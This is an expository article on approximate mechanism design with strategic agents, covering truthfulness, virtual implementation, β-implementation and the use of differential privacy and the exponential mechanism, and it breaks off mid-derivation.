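# Approximate implementation of a designer's objective when agents report strategically

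## The designer's problem: an objective, private types and strategic reports

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to set the rules for a collective decision when the people affected by it hold the information needed to decide well. A government deciding whether to build a bridge does not know what the bridge is worth to each citizen, and a seller does not know what buyers would pay. If asked, people who know how their answers will affect the decision may do better by answering falsely. For many decisions, no set of rules both brings out honest answers and leads to the best choice. Approximate implementation is the search for rules that come close, with a shortfall that is acceptably small and can be calculated.

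### Agents, types and the objective

The standard model has a designer and n agents. The designer must pick one alternative s from a finite set S. Each agent i has a type t_i, the agent's private information that matters to the outcome, and t is the list of all n true types. The utility u_i(t_i, s) is a number that measures how much agent i likes alternative s. It is assumed not to depend on the other agents' types, an assumption economists call private values.

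The designer's objective f(t, s) is a number that depends on the true types t and the alternative s. Its largest value over all alternatives is opt(t), which a designer who knew the types could achieve by choosing the best alternative. Conitzer and Sandholm define the objective in this general way in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, and the definition covers very different aims. For welfare, f is the sum of the agents' utilities. For a seller's revenue, f is the price times the number of people who would buy at that price. For a town that wants its residents to travel as little as possible to a new library, f can be minus the total distance. In each case f is a total over agents and f/n is the value per agent, which for the library is minus the average distance.

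In a direct mechanism, the designer asks each agent for its type and applies a rule, possibly random, that maps the list of reports t' to an alternative. The simplest rule treats the reports as true and picks the alternative with the highest f(t', s). It reaches opt(t) if everybody reports honestly. But the agents know the rule when they decide what to report, so they may misreport to get an alternative they prefer.

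### A seller with two possible prices

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, use a small pricing problem to show what goes wrong. A seller offers a digital good, which costs nothing to copy, to n buyers who each want one unit. For illustration, each buyer values the good at either 0.7 or 1.2, and the seller may post a single price of 0.5 or 1. At 0.5 everyone buys and revenue is 0.5n. At 1 only the high-value buyers buy, so revenue equals their number. The seller should post 1 when more than half the buyers have the high value, and 0.5 otherwise.

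With 999 buyers, 500 of whom have the high value of 1.2, the seller earns 500 at a price of 1 and 499.5 at a price of 0.5. If all buyers report honestly, the seller posts 1 and each high buyer's surplus is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. If one high buyer instead reports 0.7, the seller counts 499 high buyers, expects only 499 from the higher price, and posts 0.5. That buyer's surplus rises to 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, a gain of 0.5.

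That single lie costs the seller only half a unit of revenue, but every high buyer can reason the same way. A low report can never raise the price and may lower it, which every buyer prefers, so reporting low is at least as good as reporting high whatever the others do. If all 999 buyers are high and all report low, the seller earns 499.5 instead of a possible 999.

Buyers' incentive to lie also depends on the designer's objective. If the designer had wanted to maximise the total value of the goods to the buyers who get them, 0.5 would have been the right price from the start. With 500 high buyers, that total is 949.3 at price 0.5 and 600 at price 1. Buyers would then have agreed with the rule's choice of price and had no reason to misreport.

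### What it means for a mechanism to be truthful

The strictest of the usual requirements is that reporting one's true type be a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other report, whatever the others report. A mechanism with this property is called truthful, or strategyproof. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that the requirement needs no assumption about what agents believe about each other, and that it holds even if some of the others report irrationally. When the rule is random, agents compare expected utilities. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, distinguishes truthfulness in this sense from the stronger condition that honesty be best for every outcome of the randomization, which matters if agents dislike risk or can guess the random outcome.

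Ex post truthfulness is a weaker requirement. Honest reporting must be a best reply for every possible list of types, but only when the others report honestly too. With private values the two notions coincide in a direct mechanism, because any reports the others make would be honest for some list of types. The notions can differ when one agent's value depends on what others know. Nissim and colleagues give the example of fire insurance for apartment owners, where each owner has a private signal about a risk that the whole building shares. If the neighbours report their signals honestly, honesty may be an owner's best reply. If a neighbour hides a fault, the designer works with a wrong estimate of the owner's own valuation, and the owner may gain from a false report that offsets the neighbour's.

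Bayesian truthfulness is weaker still. All agents share a known probability distribution over types, and honesty need only be best on average over the others' types, again assuming the others are honest. Suppose two bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder wins and pays their bid. Nisan shows that bidding half one's value is an equilibrium. Against a rival who does so, a bid of x wins with probability 2x, so a bidder with value a maximises 2x(a − x) by bidding x = a/2. If bidders instead report their values and the higher one pays half the reported value, honest reporting is an equilibrium, given the uniform distribution. It isn't a dominant strategy, because a bidder with value 0.9 who learned that the rival would report 0.2 would do better to report slightly more than 0.2 and pay about 0.1.

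### The revelation principle

The step from the first auction to the second is an instance of a general result, the revelation principle. If a mechanism has a dominant strategy σ_i for each agent i, so that an agent of type t_i takes the action σ_i(t_i), we can build a direct mechanism that collects the reports t', computes the actions σ_1(t'_1), ..., σ_n(t'_n), and carries out whatever the original mechanism would have done with them. If an agent of type t_i could gain by reporting another type, it could have gained in the original mechanism by taking that type's action, and σ_i would not have been dominant. So the direct mechanism is truthful and gives the same outcomes and payments as the original. The same proof works for the ex post and Bayesian notions. Conitzer and Sandholm describe the construction as an interface layer between the agent and the old mechanism that computes the agent's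 strategic action.

Most of the theory can be limited to truthful direct mechanisms because, by this principle, if no truthful mechanism achieves a given result, no other procedure can either.

The revelation principle does not account for the possibility that an agent cannot state its type. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, note that a full utility function can be too large to communicate or too hard to compute to the required precision. Procedures with several rounds can require much less information. The principle also guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium, and there may be others with worse outcomes.

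The proof also makes two assumptions that can fail. The first is that the designer will do as promised. A seller who learns from the reports that a buyer would pay more may be tempted to reopen the deal, and a buyer who foresees this won't report honestly. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, develop a replacement for such cases, in which the design must also specify how much the designer learns. The second assumption is that false reports are costless. If some types can send a costly signal and others cannot, a direct mechanism that sends it for them may remove the difference that distinguished them. According to the literature review in *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), Kephart and Conitzer found conditions on reporting costs under which the restriction to truthful mechanisms is again harmless. The rest of the theory here assumes that reports are costless.

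### Why the exact optimum is often out of reach

By the revelation principle, the seller's question becomes which truthful mechanisms exist, and for the two prices a short calculation answers it. Let p be the probability that the seller posts 0.5, given all the reports. A high buyer's expected utility is 0.2 + 0.5p and a low buyer's is 0.2p, so both want p as large as possible. Hold the other reports fixed. If a high report led to a smaller p than a low report, high buyers would lie, and in the opposite case low buyers would. So p cannot depend on any one buyer's report, and since one can get from any list of reports to any other by changing them one at a time, p is the same for every list. Every truthful mechanism here is a fixed lottery over the two prices, and the reports are worthless. (This assumes that buyers decide freely whether to buy once they see the price. A seller who can hold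 them to the purchase that fits their report has more room.)

The obstacle in this example is a plain conflict of interest, since all the buyers want what the seller does not. Trouble also arises where agents merely disagree among themselves. A voter who ranks a over b over c, and who knows that a has no chance, does better by voting for b. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard proved in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975, shows that no voting rule worth having escapes this. Suppose that there are at least three alternatives, that the rule can select each of them, that agents may rank them in any order, and that the rule involves neither chance nor payments. Then the only truthful rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed agent's favourite always wins. With two alternatives the theorem has no force, and majority voting is truthful. (Majority voting would be truthful for the two prices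 as well. It would always pick 0.5.)

Payments let the designer maximise one objective, the sum of the agents' valuations, even when agents report strategically. Suppose each agent's utility is quasilinear, meaning that it equals a valuation v_i(s) for the chosen alternative s minus the agent's payment. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism picks the alternative with the largest total reported valuation. It charges agent i an amount that does not depend on i's report, minus the others' total reported valuation for the chosen alternative. Agent i's utility is then i's own valuation plus the others' reported valuations, less an amount that i cannot affect. The mechanism maximises this sum when i reports truthfully, so i cannot gain by misreporting. In the usual version, agent i pays the harm that i's presence does to the others. In a single-item auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest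 bid.

The result is exact and holds in dominant strategies, but its reliance on payments limits where it can be used. Suppose a seller values an item at 0.3 and a buyer values it at 0.8, and nobody pays anything unless they trade. To make honesty a dominant strategy, the buyer must pay 0.3 and the seller must receive 0.8, so somebody else must supply the missing 0.5. Nisan shows that where the possible valuations form a connected set, the rule for choosing alternatives fixes each agent's payment up to an amount that the agent's own report cannot influence, so the deficit is not peculiar to this formula. Conitzer and Sandholm call the quasilinear assumption "quite unrealistic", since it requires agents to be neutral towards risk and to value money independently of everything else about the outcome. For some decisions, such as the allocation of donated organs, law or ethics forbids payments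 altogether.

The larger limitation is that the objective has to be the sum of valuations, or something very like it. Roberts's theorem, from 1979, makes this precise. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state the conditions: at least three alternatives, each of which the rule sometimes selects; quasilinear utilities with payments; a rule without randomness; and agents whose valuations may be any real numbers whatever. Any rule that payments can make truthful must then pick the alternative that maximises

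w_1 v_1(s) + ... + w_n v_n(s) + c(s),

where the weights w_i are fixed, non-negative and not all zero, and c(s) is a fixed bonus for each alternative. The designer may favour some agents or some alternatives, and that is all. A designer who wants to make the worst-off agent's valuation as large as possible has no truthful mechanism under these conditions.

How much this rules out depends on the last condition, because real valuations are seldom arbitrary. Mishra and Sen reproduce an example with two agents, three alternatives and all valuations between 0 and 1, in which a rule outside Roberts's family is truthful with suitable payments. If types are restricted further, so that each agent either wins or loses and a single number gives the value of winning, far more rules can be made truthful. Nisan's condition requires only that a higher report never turn a winner into a loser, and a rule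 that maximises the smallest valuation satisfies it. Most problems of practical interest lie between arbitrary valuations and these single-number types, and nobody has a comparably clean description of what designers can achieve there.

### A problem that honest reports solve exactly

In one well-known case, the designer can fully achieve the objective without payments. Agents live along a street, and each agent's type is their location. The designer places one facility and wants to minimize its total distance from the agents, while each agent wants it as near as possible. Placing it at the median reported location is optimal, and no agent can gain by misreporting.

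When n is odd, placing the facility at the median minimises the total distance the agents travel. If the facility moves a distance d to the right, everyone at the median or to its left, more than half of the agents, travels d further, while each of the others saves at most d, so the total rises. The same argument applies to a move to the left. Agents also cannot gain by lying. The agent at the median already has the facility at their location. An agent to the left can change the median only by reporting a location to the right of the median, which moves the facility further away, and the same reasoning applies in reverse to an agent on the right. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, observe that even a group of agents who coordinate their lies cannot all gain.

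The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that agents may rank the alternatives in any order, so it does not rule out the median here. Each agent has a favourite spot and likes places less the further they lie from it in either direction, a pattern known as single-peaked preferences. Moulin showed that, with such preferences on a line, every truthful rule that treats agents alike and never picks a place when everyone prefers another amounts to adding n − 1 fixed "phantom" reports to the n real ones and taking the median of them all. Putting every phantom at the far left, for example, gives the rule that always selects the leftmost report.

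Small changes to the problem undo that result. If three agents live at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and the designer wants to minimize the longest journey instead of the total, the best location is 0.45, the midpoint between the outermost agents. But the agent at 0.8 can move it to 0.55 by reporting 1. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a longest journey less than twice the minimum.

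If the objective is still total distance but the town may build only at certain sites, choosing the permitted site nearest the median is still truthful, according to *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020), but it may not be optimal. With sites only at 0 and 1 and agents at 0.45, 0.45 and 1, the rule builds at 0 for a total distance of 1.9, while building at 1 would give 1.1. With two facilities, agents can manipulate a rule that chooses the exact optimum, even if the town may build anywhere on the line.

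### Two ways of asking for less

Nissim and colleagues describe the response to these results as lowering the bar, which a designer can do in two ways. The first way is to keep the exact objective and settle for a weaker notion of equilibrium, usually the Bayesian one, as a large part of economics has done. The Bayesian approach depends on everyone knowing the distribution of types. Lubin and Parkes (2012), in *Approximate Strategyproofness*, discuss another way to relax the incentive requirement, in which agents may gain a little by lying. The second way is to keep truthfulness and accept a choice whose value is close to opt(t). Computer scientists had long accepted approximate answers because exact ones took too long to compute. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed accepting them to get honest reports, even where the exact answer is easy to find.

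Neither concession is sure to be enough by itself, as the two-price example shows. If the buyers' values are independent draws from a known distribution and the seller asks only for Bayesian truthfulness, the argument about p still applies on average. A buyer's report cannot change the expected probability of the low price, so the seller's expected revenue is no better than under a fixed lottery. If the seller instead insists on dominant strategies but accepts an approximate optimum, a fixed lottery that posts 0.5 with probability p loses 0.5p per buyer when all values are high and 0.5(1 − p) when all are low. The best guarantee comes from p = 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 per buyer regardless of the number of buyers. To make this loss shrink as the number of buyers grows, the seller must also relax truthfulness slightly, or gain some control over what buyers do after the price is posted.

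## What counts as implementing an objective approximately

A seller who posts a price of 0.5 when 1 was the better price has chosen the wrong alternative, but may lose almost no revenue. With 500 high buyers out of 999, a price of 0.5 earns 499.5 and a price of 1 earns 500, a difference of one part in a thousand. The choice matters much more to the buyers, since 499 of them go without the good at the higher price.

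In other cases, even a small chance of the wrong alternative is very harmful. Suppose a town can draw its water from either of two wells, and only the residents know which one has made them ill. The good well is worth 1 to each resident and the bad one is worth −500. A mechanism that picks the good well 99 times out of 100 gives each resident an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 500 = −4.01. The town could instead bring in water by tanker, worth 0.9 to each resident. Tankers are never the best alternative, but a mechanism that always orders them loses only 0.1 per resident, compared with 5.01 for the mechanism that usually picks the good well.

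A mechanism can be close in probability, if it picks the intended alternative with probability at least 1 − ε, or close in value, if the expected f(t, s) is nearly opt(t). Converting one guarantee into the other requires further facts about f. If the worst alternative is at most R worse per agent than the best, a mechanism that errs with probability ε loses at most εR per agent. In the wells example, R is 501. Conversely, if every wrong alternative is at least δ worse per agent than the best, a mechanism that loses β per agent errs with probability at most β/δ. With 500 high buyers, δ is only about 0.0005, so a seller who loses about 0.0005 per buyer may still be posting the wrong price every time.

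### Virtual implementation

Economists worked out closeness in probability first, calling it virtual implementation. The designer starts from a rule that assigns an alternative, or a lottery over alternatives, to every list of types. The rule is virtually implementable if, for every ε > 0, some mechanism has equilibrium outcomes within ε of the rule's in probability, whatever the types. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust virtual implementation*, distinguish this from full implementation, which requires every equilibrium, not just the honest one, to produce the right outcome. Economists usually require both.

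The first results assumed that agents know one another's types and only the designer does not. The designer can then get the truth in some equilibrium fairly easily, by asking everyone and punishing disagreement. But agents may also agree on a false answer. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, uses the story of King Solomon to illustrate this problem. Ann and Beth both claim a baby, and both know who the mother is. The mother would rather see the other woman take the baby than see Solomon cut it in two, and the impostor has the opposite preference.

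Solomon wants to give the baby to its mother. Suppose that some mechanism without lotteries has an equilibrium in which Ann, who is the mother, gets the baby. Now suppose instead that Beth is the mother. Ann still likes this outcome best, and Beth now prefers it to cutting the baby in half, whereas before she ranked it lower. This gives neither woman a new reason to change what she does, so Ann still gets the baby in equilibrium, even though Beth is the mother.

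A small lottery breaks the false agreement. When both women name Ann as the mother, Solomon gives Ann the baby with probability 1 − ε and orders the cut with probability ε. Beth may lodge a dissent, which changes only the second part: instead of a certain cut, there is an even chance of the cut and of Ann getting the baby. If Beth is the impostor, Beth prefers the cut, and dissent makes things worse for Beth. If Beth is the mother, dissent is an improvement. The women can therefore agree on Ann only when Ann is the mother, however small ε is, and a matching rule prevents a false agreement on Beth. (A complete mechanism also needs rules for all the other messages the women might send.)

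Matsushima in 1988 and Abreu and Sen in 1991 independently showed how widely this idea applies. As Serrano states the result, if there are at least three agents and none is indifferent among all the alternatives, a designer can virtually implement any rule whose outcome changes only when some agent's ranking of lotteries changes. An agent whose ranking changes must have reversed the order of some pair of lotteries. If the designer gives every alternative a little probability, the designer can always shift some probability from one of these lotteries to the other, as Solomon does for Beth.

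Serrano's general proof removes unwanted equilibria by letting dissenting agents name whole numbers, with the highest number winning, so an agent always has a reason to name a higher one. Critics found the device unnatural. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, avoided it. Their finite mechanisms can virtually implement any rule with three or more agents, under very weak conditions. They assume only that agents discard strictly dominated strategies, then discard those that become strictly dominated as a result, and so on. Glazer and Rosenthal objected to this heavy reliance on repeated deletion. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, replied that decision theorists accept this kind of reasoning elsewhere, and that agents who all move at once cannot rationalise a strategy that the deletion has removed.

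### Lotteries when types are private

Suppose now that each agent knows only its own type. Small lotteries can still reward honesty if an agent's possible types rank lotteries differently. For example, suppose an agent's utilities for alternatives a, b and c are 1, 0.6 and 0 if it is of the first type, and 1, 0.2 and 0 if it is of the second. Both types rank the alternatives in the same order. But if the agent can choose between b for certain and a gamble that gives a with probability 0.4 and c otherwise, the first type takes b and the second takes the gamble. The gamble is worth 0.4 to either type, so each would lose 0.2 by choosing as the other does. Serrano and Vohra (2002), in *A Characterization of Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, prove that a designer can find such a menu for each agent, with one lottery for each type, whenever no two types of the agent rank all lotteries alike and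 no type is indifferent among all lotteries.

The designer then mixes the menus into the intended rule. With probability 1 − ε the mechanism applies the rule to the reports. With probability ε it draws one of the n agents at random and runs the lottery that fits that agent's report. In the example, a false report lowers the agent's expected payoff from the lottery by 0.2ε/n. If honesty was already at least as good as lying under the rule, it's now strictly better for every positive ε. *Strictly strategy-proof auctions* (2018) shows more generally that, in auctions with private values, any mechanism in which honesty is weakly dominant is close to another in which it is strictly dominant.

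The lottery can break ties in favour of honesty, but it can't outweigh a substantial gain from lying unless the mechanism uses it most of the time. If a lie gains 0.1 under the rule and there are ten agents, 0.2ε/10 must exceed 0.1(1 − ε). This requires ε above 0.83, so the mechanism applies the rule less than 17% of the time.

No mechanism can approximate a rule arbitrarily closely unless the rule is incentive compatible, meaning that no type gains by imitating another when the other agents are honest. Let utilities lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that under the rule some type gains δ from such imitation. If a mechanism's equilibrium outcomes are within ε of the rule's for every list of types, every expected utility is within ε as well. Imitating the other type's behaviour in the mechanism then gains at least δ − 2ε. This is positive when ε is below δ/2, which contradicts equilibrium. Bergemann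 and Morris call this a standard argument.

The revenue-maximising price fails the condition badly, because the high buyer in the example gains 0.5 by reporting low. Every truthful mechanism for choosing between the two prices is a fixed lottery. The right price with 500 high buyers differs from the right price with 499, so the lottery must post the wrong price with probability at least one half in at least one of these cases. A menu of lotteries can't separate the buyers either, because both types prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give the low price.

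Duggan (1997), in *Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, found that incentive compatibility is necessary and almost sufficient for virtual implementation. Serrano and Vohra (2001), in *Some Limitations of Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, described environments in which designers can virtually implement only constant rules, which ignore types. Their 2002 paper shows that such environments are exceptional. If there are at least three alternatives, nearly every environment has types that differ in the required way, and in those environments a designer can virtually implement every incentive-compatible rule.

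These results assume that the designer knows what agents believe about one another. Bergemann and Morris drop that assumption and find a tighter limit when agents' values depend on each other's information. If each of n agents values a good at its own signal plus γ times the sum of the others' signals, a designer can tell types apart only when |γ| < 1/(n − 1), which is 0.1 for eleven agents. When the designer has partial knowledge of beliefs, Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2007), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information*, recover the positive result for nearly all environments with three or more alternatives.

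Proofs that rely on repeated deletion use tiny punishments that hurt one agent without hurting the others, and no such punishments exist when all agents want the same thing. Kunimoto and Serrano (2010), in *A New Necessary Condition for Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, show that in that case the rule must also leave the agents no joint deception that they would all prefer to the truth. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), implementation by simple mechanisms, finite and direct, remains a main unsolved problem when agents have private information.

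### Close in value: β-implementation

Virtual implementation works for small groups and can make the error arbitrarily small, but as Nissim and colleagues point out, it starts from rules that are already incentive compatible, so it does not help a seller who wants revenue. More rules count as approximations if they are judged by the value of the objective they achieve. Suppose the probability of the low price falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the number of high reports rises from 400 to 600. A single report then moves that probability by 0.005, and the most a high buyer can gain by lying drops from 0.5 to 0.0025. If everyone is honest, expected revenue is never more than about 12.6 below the optimum, or 0.013 per buyer, because the seller randomizes only where the two prices earn similar amounts.

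But reporting low remains dominant even though the gain is only 0.0025, and if all the buyers are high and report low, the seller still loses half the possible revenue. A useful definition has to refer to the reports agents will actually make.

Nissim and colleagues do this by evaluating the objective at the agents' strategies. Let W be a list of strategies, one for each agent, so that W(t) is the list of reports when the true types are t. A mechanism M β-implements f if

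E_{s ~ M(W(t))}[f(t, s)] ≥ opt(t) − βn for every list of types t,

where E is the expected value over the mechanism's random choice of s. The three versions differ in which W must satisfy the inequality:

- In strictly dominant strategies, it must hold for any W in which each agent's strategy is strictly dominant.
- In ex post Nash equilibrium, it must hold for at least one W that is such an equilibrium.
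- In undominated strategies, it must hold for every W made up of strategies that are not dominated. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy is at least as good in every case and better in at least one.

Under a literal reading, any mechanism without dominant strategies satisfies the first version, because there is no W to check. Nissim and colleagues close this gap by proving separately that their mechanism is strictly truthful when agents' best reactions depend only on their own types. When every agent has a strictly dominant strategy, there is exactly one W, and the designer knows what each agent will report.

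A mechanism can satisfy the ex post version and still have an equilibrium that gives a bad outcome. In a second-price auction, for example, two bidders have values between 0 and 1, and the designer wants the item to go to whoever values it more. Honest bidding is an equilibrium and achieves this exactly, so the auction passes with β = 0. But it is also an equilibrium for the first bidder always to bid 1 and the second always to bid 0. The first bidder wins and pays nothing, and the second could win only by paying 1, which is at least what the item is worth to that bidder, so neither can do better, whatever their values. If the item is worth 0 to the first bidder and 1 to the second, the first still gets it and the whole value is lost.

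The auction would fail if the inequality had to hold in every ex post equilibrium. It satisfies the requirement in undominated strategies, because any bid other than one's true value is dominated, and removing those bids removes the bad equilibrium. The undominated version also doesn't require agents to predict each other's behavior or settle on the same equilibrium. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) starts from the pessimistic view of equilibria. The designer values each mechanism at its worst equilibrium and looks for the one whose worst equilibrium is best, counting a payoff as achievable if nearby mechanisms approach it.

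A guarantee can hold for every undominated strategy even when agents have several. Nissim and colleagues use such a guarantee for placing facilities when agents may live anywhere between 0 and 1. In their mechanism, honesty dominates any report further than a small distance r from the agent's true location, but agents may still misreport by up to r. This changes each agent's apparent distance to any set of facilities by at most r. The designer may therefore misjudge the chosen sites by up to r per agent and the best sites by up to another r, so misreporting adds at most 2r per agent to the loss. The distance r shrinks as the number of agents grows.

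### When only some agents are sure to be truthful

Sometimes a designer can make truthful reporting strictly best for most agents but not all. Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2018) study this problem in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, where agents care what the outcome reveals about them and a few care so much that the mechanism cannot compensate them. They call an agent participating if truthful reporting is strictly dominant for that agent. A mechanism approximately implements the objective f if it picks a nearly optimal alternative when the participating agents report truthfully and everyone else reports arbitrarily.

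The order of the quantifiers matters. The designer first fixes the mechanism M and a permitted loss L, which may depend on n and on how many agents are non-participating. Then:

for every list t of true types, with P the set of participating agents,

for every list t' of reports in which t'_i = t_i for each agent i in P,

E_{s ~ M(t')}[f(t, s)] ≥ opt(t) − L.

The reports t' determine the lottery over alternatives, while the true types t determine what that lottery is worth. Since t covers all n agents, the designer has to serve the real interests even of people who gave false reports. The set P also has to be settled before the reports come in. A designer who could name the participants afterwards might count a liar among them whenever the outcome was bad, and then claim that the condition had never applied. (L here is an additive loss. One could instead ask for a fixed fraction of opt(t).)

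If no agent participates, the condition is harder to meet because the inequality must hold for every combination of t and t'. The agents might send the same reports whatever their types, so the lottery that M runs on those reports must be good enough for every t. A mechanism can therefore meet the condition only if some lottery fixed in advance would also meet it. For the two prices, this means a loss of at least 0.25 per buyer. The rule that takes reports at face value does worse. If all 999 buyers are low and all report high, the seller posts 1, sells nothing and loses 0.5 per buyer. This case counts because the definition allows non-participating agents to act against their own interests, as low buyers do when they report high.

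If all agents participate, t' must equal t. The condition then reduces to β-implementation in strictly dominant strategies, with β = L/n.

For some objectives, no mechanism gives a good approximation if even one agent may misreport. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz give an example in which the value depends on whether the number of agents whose utility exceeds some threshold is even or odd. Alternative A is worth 1 per agent if the number is even, B is worth 1 per agent if it is odd, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. If n − 1 agents report truthfully and one reports arbitrarily, the same reports can arise whether the true number is even or odd. A mechanism that picks A with probability p on those reports loses 1 − p per agent in the even case and p in the odd case, so it loses at least half in one of them. Even when n is large and all but one of the agents have a strict incentive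 to be honest, the designer can guarantee no more than a coin toss would.

A dominant strategy is best for an agent whatever the others do, but what the others do can still keep the designer from achieving the objective. *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* gives an example with a less contrived objective. A publisher wants to know which of its magazines is the most popular, and sends each reader a free copy of the magazine that the reader names. Readers do not care which magazine wins, so naming their favourite is strictly best whatever the other readers do.

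Suppose that 539 of 1,000 readers prefer magazine A, 461 prefer magazine B, and the publisher picks the magazine with more votes. Forty of the readers who prefer A vote for B because they don't want anyone to guess their taste from the result. The count is now 499 to 501, so the publisher picks B, even though 78 fewer readers prefer it. The other 960 readers vote honestly and have as much reason to do so as before, since the copy each of them receives depends only on that reader's own answer.

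The damage is limited because each reader has only one vote. A false answer takes one vote from A and adds one to B, so forty of them can hide a lead of at most 80. The paper's bound on the loss for general objectives likewise contains a separate term that grows with the number of non-participating agents. The poll's limit doesn't depend on why the forty gave false answers, so it would be the same if they were faulty players, who fail to act optimally and whose identity the publisher does not know.

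## Limiting how much one agent can change the outcome

In the magazine poll, false answers did limited damage because each reader had only one vote. An agent who can barely change the outcome also has little to gain by lying. The seller's rule, which gradually lowered the chance of the cheap price as high reports rose, already relied on this effect, but it was designed for one problem. The general method came from computer scientists working on database privacy.

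### Sensitivity

The sensitivity Δ of an objective f is the most that f(t, s) can change when one agent's type changes and the alternative s stays the same. If f is the sum of n utilities that each lie between 0 and 1, one agent can change it by at most 1, so Δ = 1 and the average utility f/n changes by at most 1/n. The revenue of the two-price seller also has Δ = 1. If a buyer's value drops from 1.2 to 0.7, revenue falls by 1 at a price of 1 because the buyer stops buying, but stays the same at a price of 0.5 because the buyer still buys.

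When a seller has only one item, one agent can change revenue by the maximum possible amount. Suppose the item is a painting that nobody values, so every price earns nothing. If one agent's value rises from 0 to 1, a price of 1 earns 1. The change is again 1, but 1 is now the most the seller could ever earn, whereas the seller of a digital good may earn hundreds. So Δ has to be small compared with the objective's maximum possible value. Nissim and colleagues scale every objective to lie between 0 and 1 and require that one agent change it by at most a fixed multiple of 1/n. Single-item revenue doesn't meet this requirement, although they note that it fails only at unusual lists of types. If values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, one agent typically changes the maximum revenue by only about 1/n.

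Low sensitivity doesn't remove the motive to lie, because it limits how much one report can change f for a fixed alternative, and even a small change in f can change which alternative is chosen. With 500 high buyers out of 999, one false report changes the revenue at price 1 by a single unit, yet it lowers the best price and gains the liar 0.5. The designer must also stop small changes in f from causing large changes in the choice, which requires randomizing the choice.

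### Differential privacy as a bound on influence

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006, so that the holder of a database could publish facts about a population while disclosing very little about any one person in it. A random mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for any two lists of reports t' and t'' that differ in one agent's report, and for every alternative s,

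Pr[M(t') = s] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(t'') = s].

The bound works in both directions because either list may come first. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. If an alternative has a 20% chance of being chosen, one agent can raise that chance to at most 22.1% or lower it to no less than 18.1%.

A private mechanism must randomize if its choice depends on the reports. If it never picks an alternative s on some list of reports, then it never picks s on any list that differs in one report. Changing reports one at a time can reach every other list, so an alternative that has positive probability on one list has positive probability on every list.

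The definition leads to near-indifference in a few lines. Suppose an agent's utility u(s) lies between 0 and 1 for every alternative. Take any two reports a and b that the agent might send, hold the others' reports fixed, and write P_a(s) and P_b(s) for the resulting probabilities. The expected utilities are U_a = Σ P_a(s)u(s) and U_b = Σ P_b(s)u(s). Privacy bounds every term of the first sum by e^ε times the matching term of the second, so U_a ≤ e^ε U_b, and therefore

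U_a − U_b ≤ (e^ε − 1)U_b ≤ e^ε − 1 < 2ε for 0 < ε ≤ 1.

The last step holds because e^ε − 1 is convex, so for ε between 0 and 1 it is at most (e − 1)ε, or about 1.72ε. No report can beat another by 2ε, whatever the others do, so truthful reporting is 2ε-dominant. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, gets a bound of ε by bounding U_b from below: U_b ≥ e^(−ε)U_a ≥ (1 − ε)U_a ≥ U_a − ε.

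Roth warns that the argument needs utilities that are never negative. An agent who is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 has an expected utility of 0. A slight shift in the probabilities toward the gain makes the expectation positive, but no multiple of 0 is positive. Adding a constant to all of the agent's utilities, so that none is negative, fixes this. If the utilities span a range of width w, the bound becomes 2εw.

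The proof uses nothing about u except its range, so the designer doesn't need to know what agents want from the outcome or what they expect to happen to them afterwards because of it. Conversely, if U_a ≤ e^ε U_b for every non-negative utility function, the mechanism is ε-differentially private. This follows from letting u equal 1 on any set of alternatives and 0 elsewhere. A designer who knows the agents' preferences can therefore rely on a weaker condition than privacy. For example, the gradual price rule is not ε-differentially private for any ε, because it never posts 0.5 when there are 600 high reports but posts it with probability 0.005 when there are 599. Its buyers still gain little from lying.

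### The exponential mechanism

McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), were the first to use this link between privacy and honest reporting, and they supplied a mechanism that works for any objective on a finite set of alternatives. The exponential mechanism picks s with probability

exp(ε f(t', s) / 2Δ) / Z(t'), where Z(t') is the sum of exp(ε f(t', r) / 2Δ) over all alternatives r.

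An alternative that is better by 2Δ/ε is e times as likely to be chosen. With ε near 0 the choice is almost uniform, and with a very large ε the mechanism almost always picks the best alternative for the reported types.

When one agent changes its report, f changes by at most Δ for each alternative, so the exponent changes by at most ε/2. The numerator of an alternative's probability therefore grows by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Each term of the normalizing sum Z shrinks by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so Z does too. The probability grows by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) · e^(ε/2) = e^ε, which makes the exponential mechanism ε-differentially private.

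For accuracy, suppose the reports are true and consider the alternatives that fall short of opt(t) by x or more. Each has a weight of at most exp(ε(opt(t) − x) / 2Δ), and there are at most |S| of them. The total weight Z is at least that of the best alternative, exp(ε opt(t) / 2Δ). Dividing, the mechanism picks one of the bad alternatives with probability at most |S| · exp(−εx / 2Δ). Set this equal to a tolerated probability of failure ρ and solve for x. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the shortfall is less than

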